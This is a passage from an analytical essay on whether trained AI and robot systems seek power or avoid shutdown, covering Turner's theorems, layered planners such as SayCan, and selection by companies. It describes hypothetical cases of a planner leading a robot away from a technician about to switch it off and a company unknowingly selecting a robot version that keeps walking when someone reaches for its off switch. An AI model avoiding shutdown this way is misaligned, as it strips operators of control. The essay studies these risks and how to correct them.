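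A claim about "most" reward functions also may not apply to the ones engineers use, because engineers don't choose them at random. Suppose a designer deducts 1 point per time step to make a robot hurry, and 20 points for a fall that ends the run. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot has no prospect of finishing its task soon, it loses up to 100 points by continuing and only 20 by falling at once, so the optimal policy is to fall. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking.

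In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli weakened the most criticized assumption, that policies are optimal. They considered decision procedures that one can *retarget* by changing a parameter, including procedures that settle for a good enough option. If changing the parameter can steer a procedure toward many outcomes that keep it running but only a few that end it, most settings of the parameter lead it to keep running. The argument still relies on counting settings and doesn't show which ones training reaches, so Belrose and Pope's objection to counting also applies to it.

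Turner, the theorems' first author, has since criticized how people use such arguments. Turner now considers the phrase "optimal policy" misleading, because it suggests that the policy ought to pursue the reward, and prefers "reinforcement-maximizing policy". In a 2024 memo, Turner also rejected counting arguments for deceptive AI. The theorems remain mathematically valid, but Turner no longer treats optimality as a good guide to what trained networks do.

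### Long tasks and planners above reflexes

Walking and racing suit reactive control because the same few situations recur and mistakes show up within seconds. A robot that has to visit ten places in whatever sequence a customer chooses could be given any of 3,628,800 sequences. Training can't include them all, and storing a separate response for each would waste weights. A system that can work out the consequences of a new sequence needs only one method for all of them.

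The Sokoban network suggests that training can produce a planning method without anyone building it in. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that a sufficiently flexible agent must at least encode the information that planning requires. They point out that an agent therefore can't generalize reliably over long tasks in a domain whose workings can't be learned.

Belrose and Pope's argument that goal slots are inefficient holds for a network with one task but is weaker for a system that customers can direct toward thousands of tasks. Such a system has to take a goal as an input, as BFM-Zero does, and its developers will accept the inefficiency because they can sell the flexibility. Whoever writes the instructions still sets the goal, so the slot leads to the feared kind of optimizer only if the system also acquires aims that persist when the instructions change. Commercial demand for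 flexible systems doesn't by itself favor that.

A reactive controller can also be one layer of a system that plans. In Google's SayCan project of 2022, a language model estimated which of a robot's learned skills, such as finding a sponge, would be a useful next step toward a spoken request. Learned value functions estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carried out the skill with the best combined score, then repeated the process. The skills themselves needed no information about the request.

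A walking policy could serve in the same way. Suppose a planner has to deliver parcels all day and predicts that the battery will run out by noon. It sends velocity commands that take the robot to a charger, and the walking policy follows them as it would any others. If the planner predicted that a technician was about to switch the robot off and sent commands that led away from the technician, the policy would follow those too. The planner determines whether the combined system acquires resources or avoids shutdown, so evidence that the walking policy works by reflex doesn't show that the system will do neither.

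The division does give operators a place to intervene. The planner can control the legs only through a few numbers that a person can log or limit, and the robot can't perform movements its lower layer never learned. This protection shrinks as the lower layer becomes more versatile, and it is missing when a single network handles both planning and motor commands.

### The optimizer outside the robot

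When a frozen policy fails, engineers change the simulator or the reward and train another policy. Companies then keep the versions that perform best. This larger process includes comparing outcomes, and it continues after any particular policy has stopped learning.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a delivery robot. When a staff member reaches for the off switch, the first version stops, but the second keeps walking because of some accident of training. The first completes 90 of 100 deliveries and the second completes 95. If the company looks only at deliveries, it keeps the second version. It has then selected for resistance to being switched off without intending to, and neither robot needs a concept of being switched off for this to happen.

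A goal reductionist can accept this example, since people can observe the behavior and train it away. The company could credit the obedient robot with the five deliveries it lost to interruptions. The two versions would then tie at 95, and selection would no longer favor walking away. To make that correction, someone has to notice the interruptions in the test records or think to stage them before the robots are in use.
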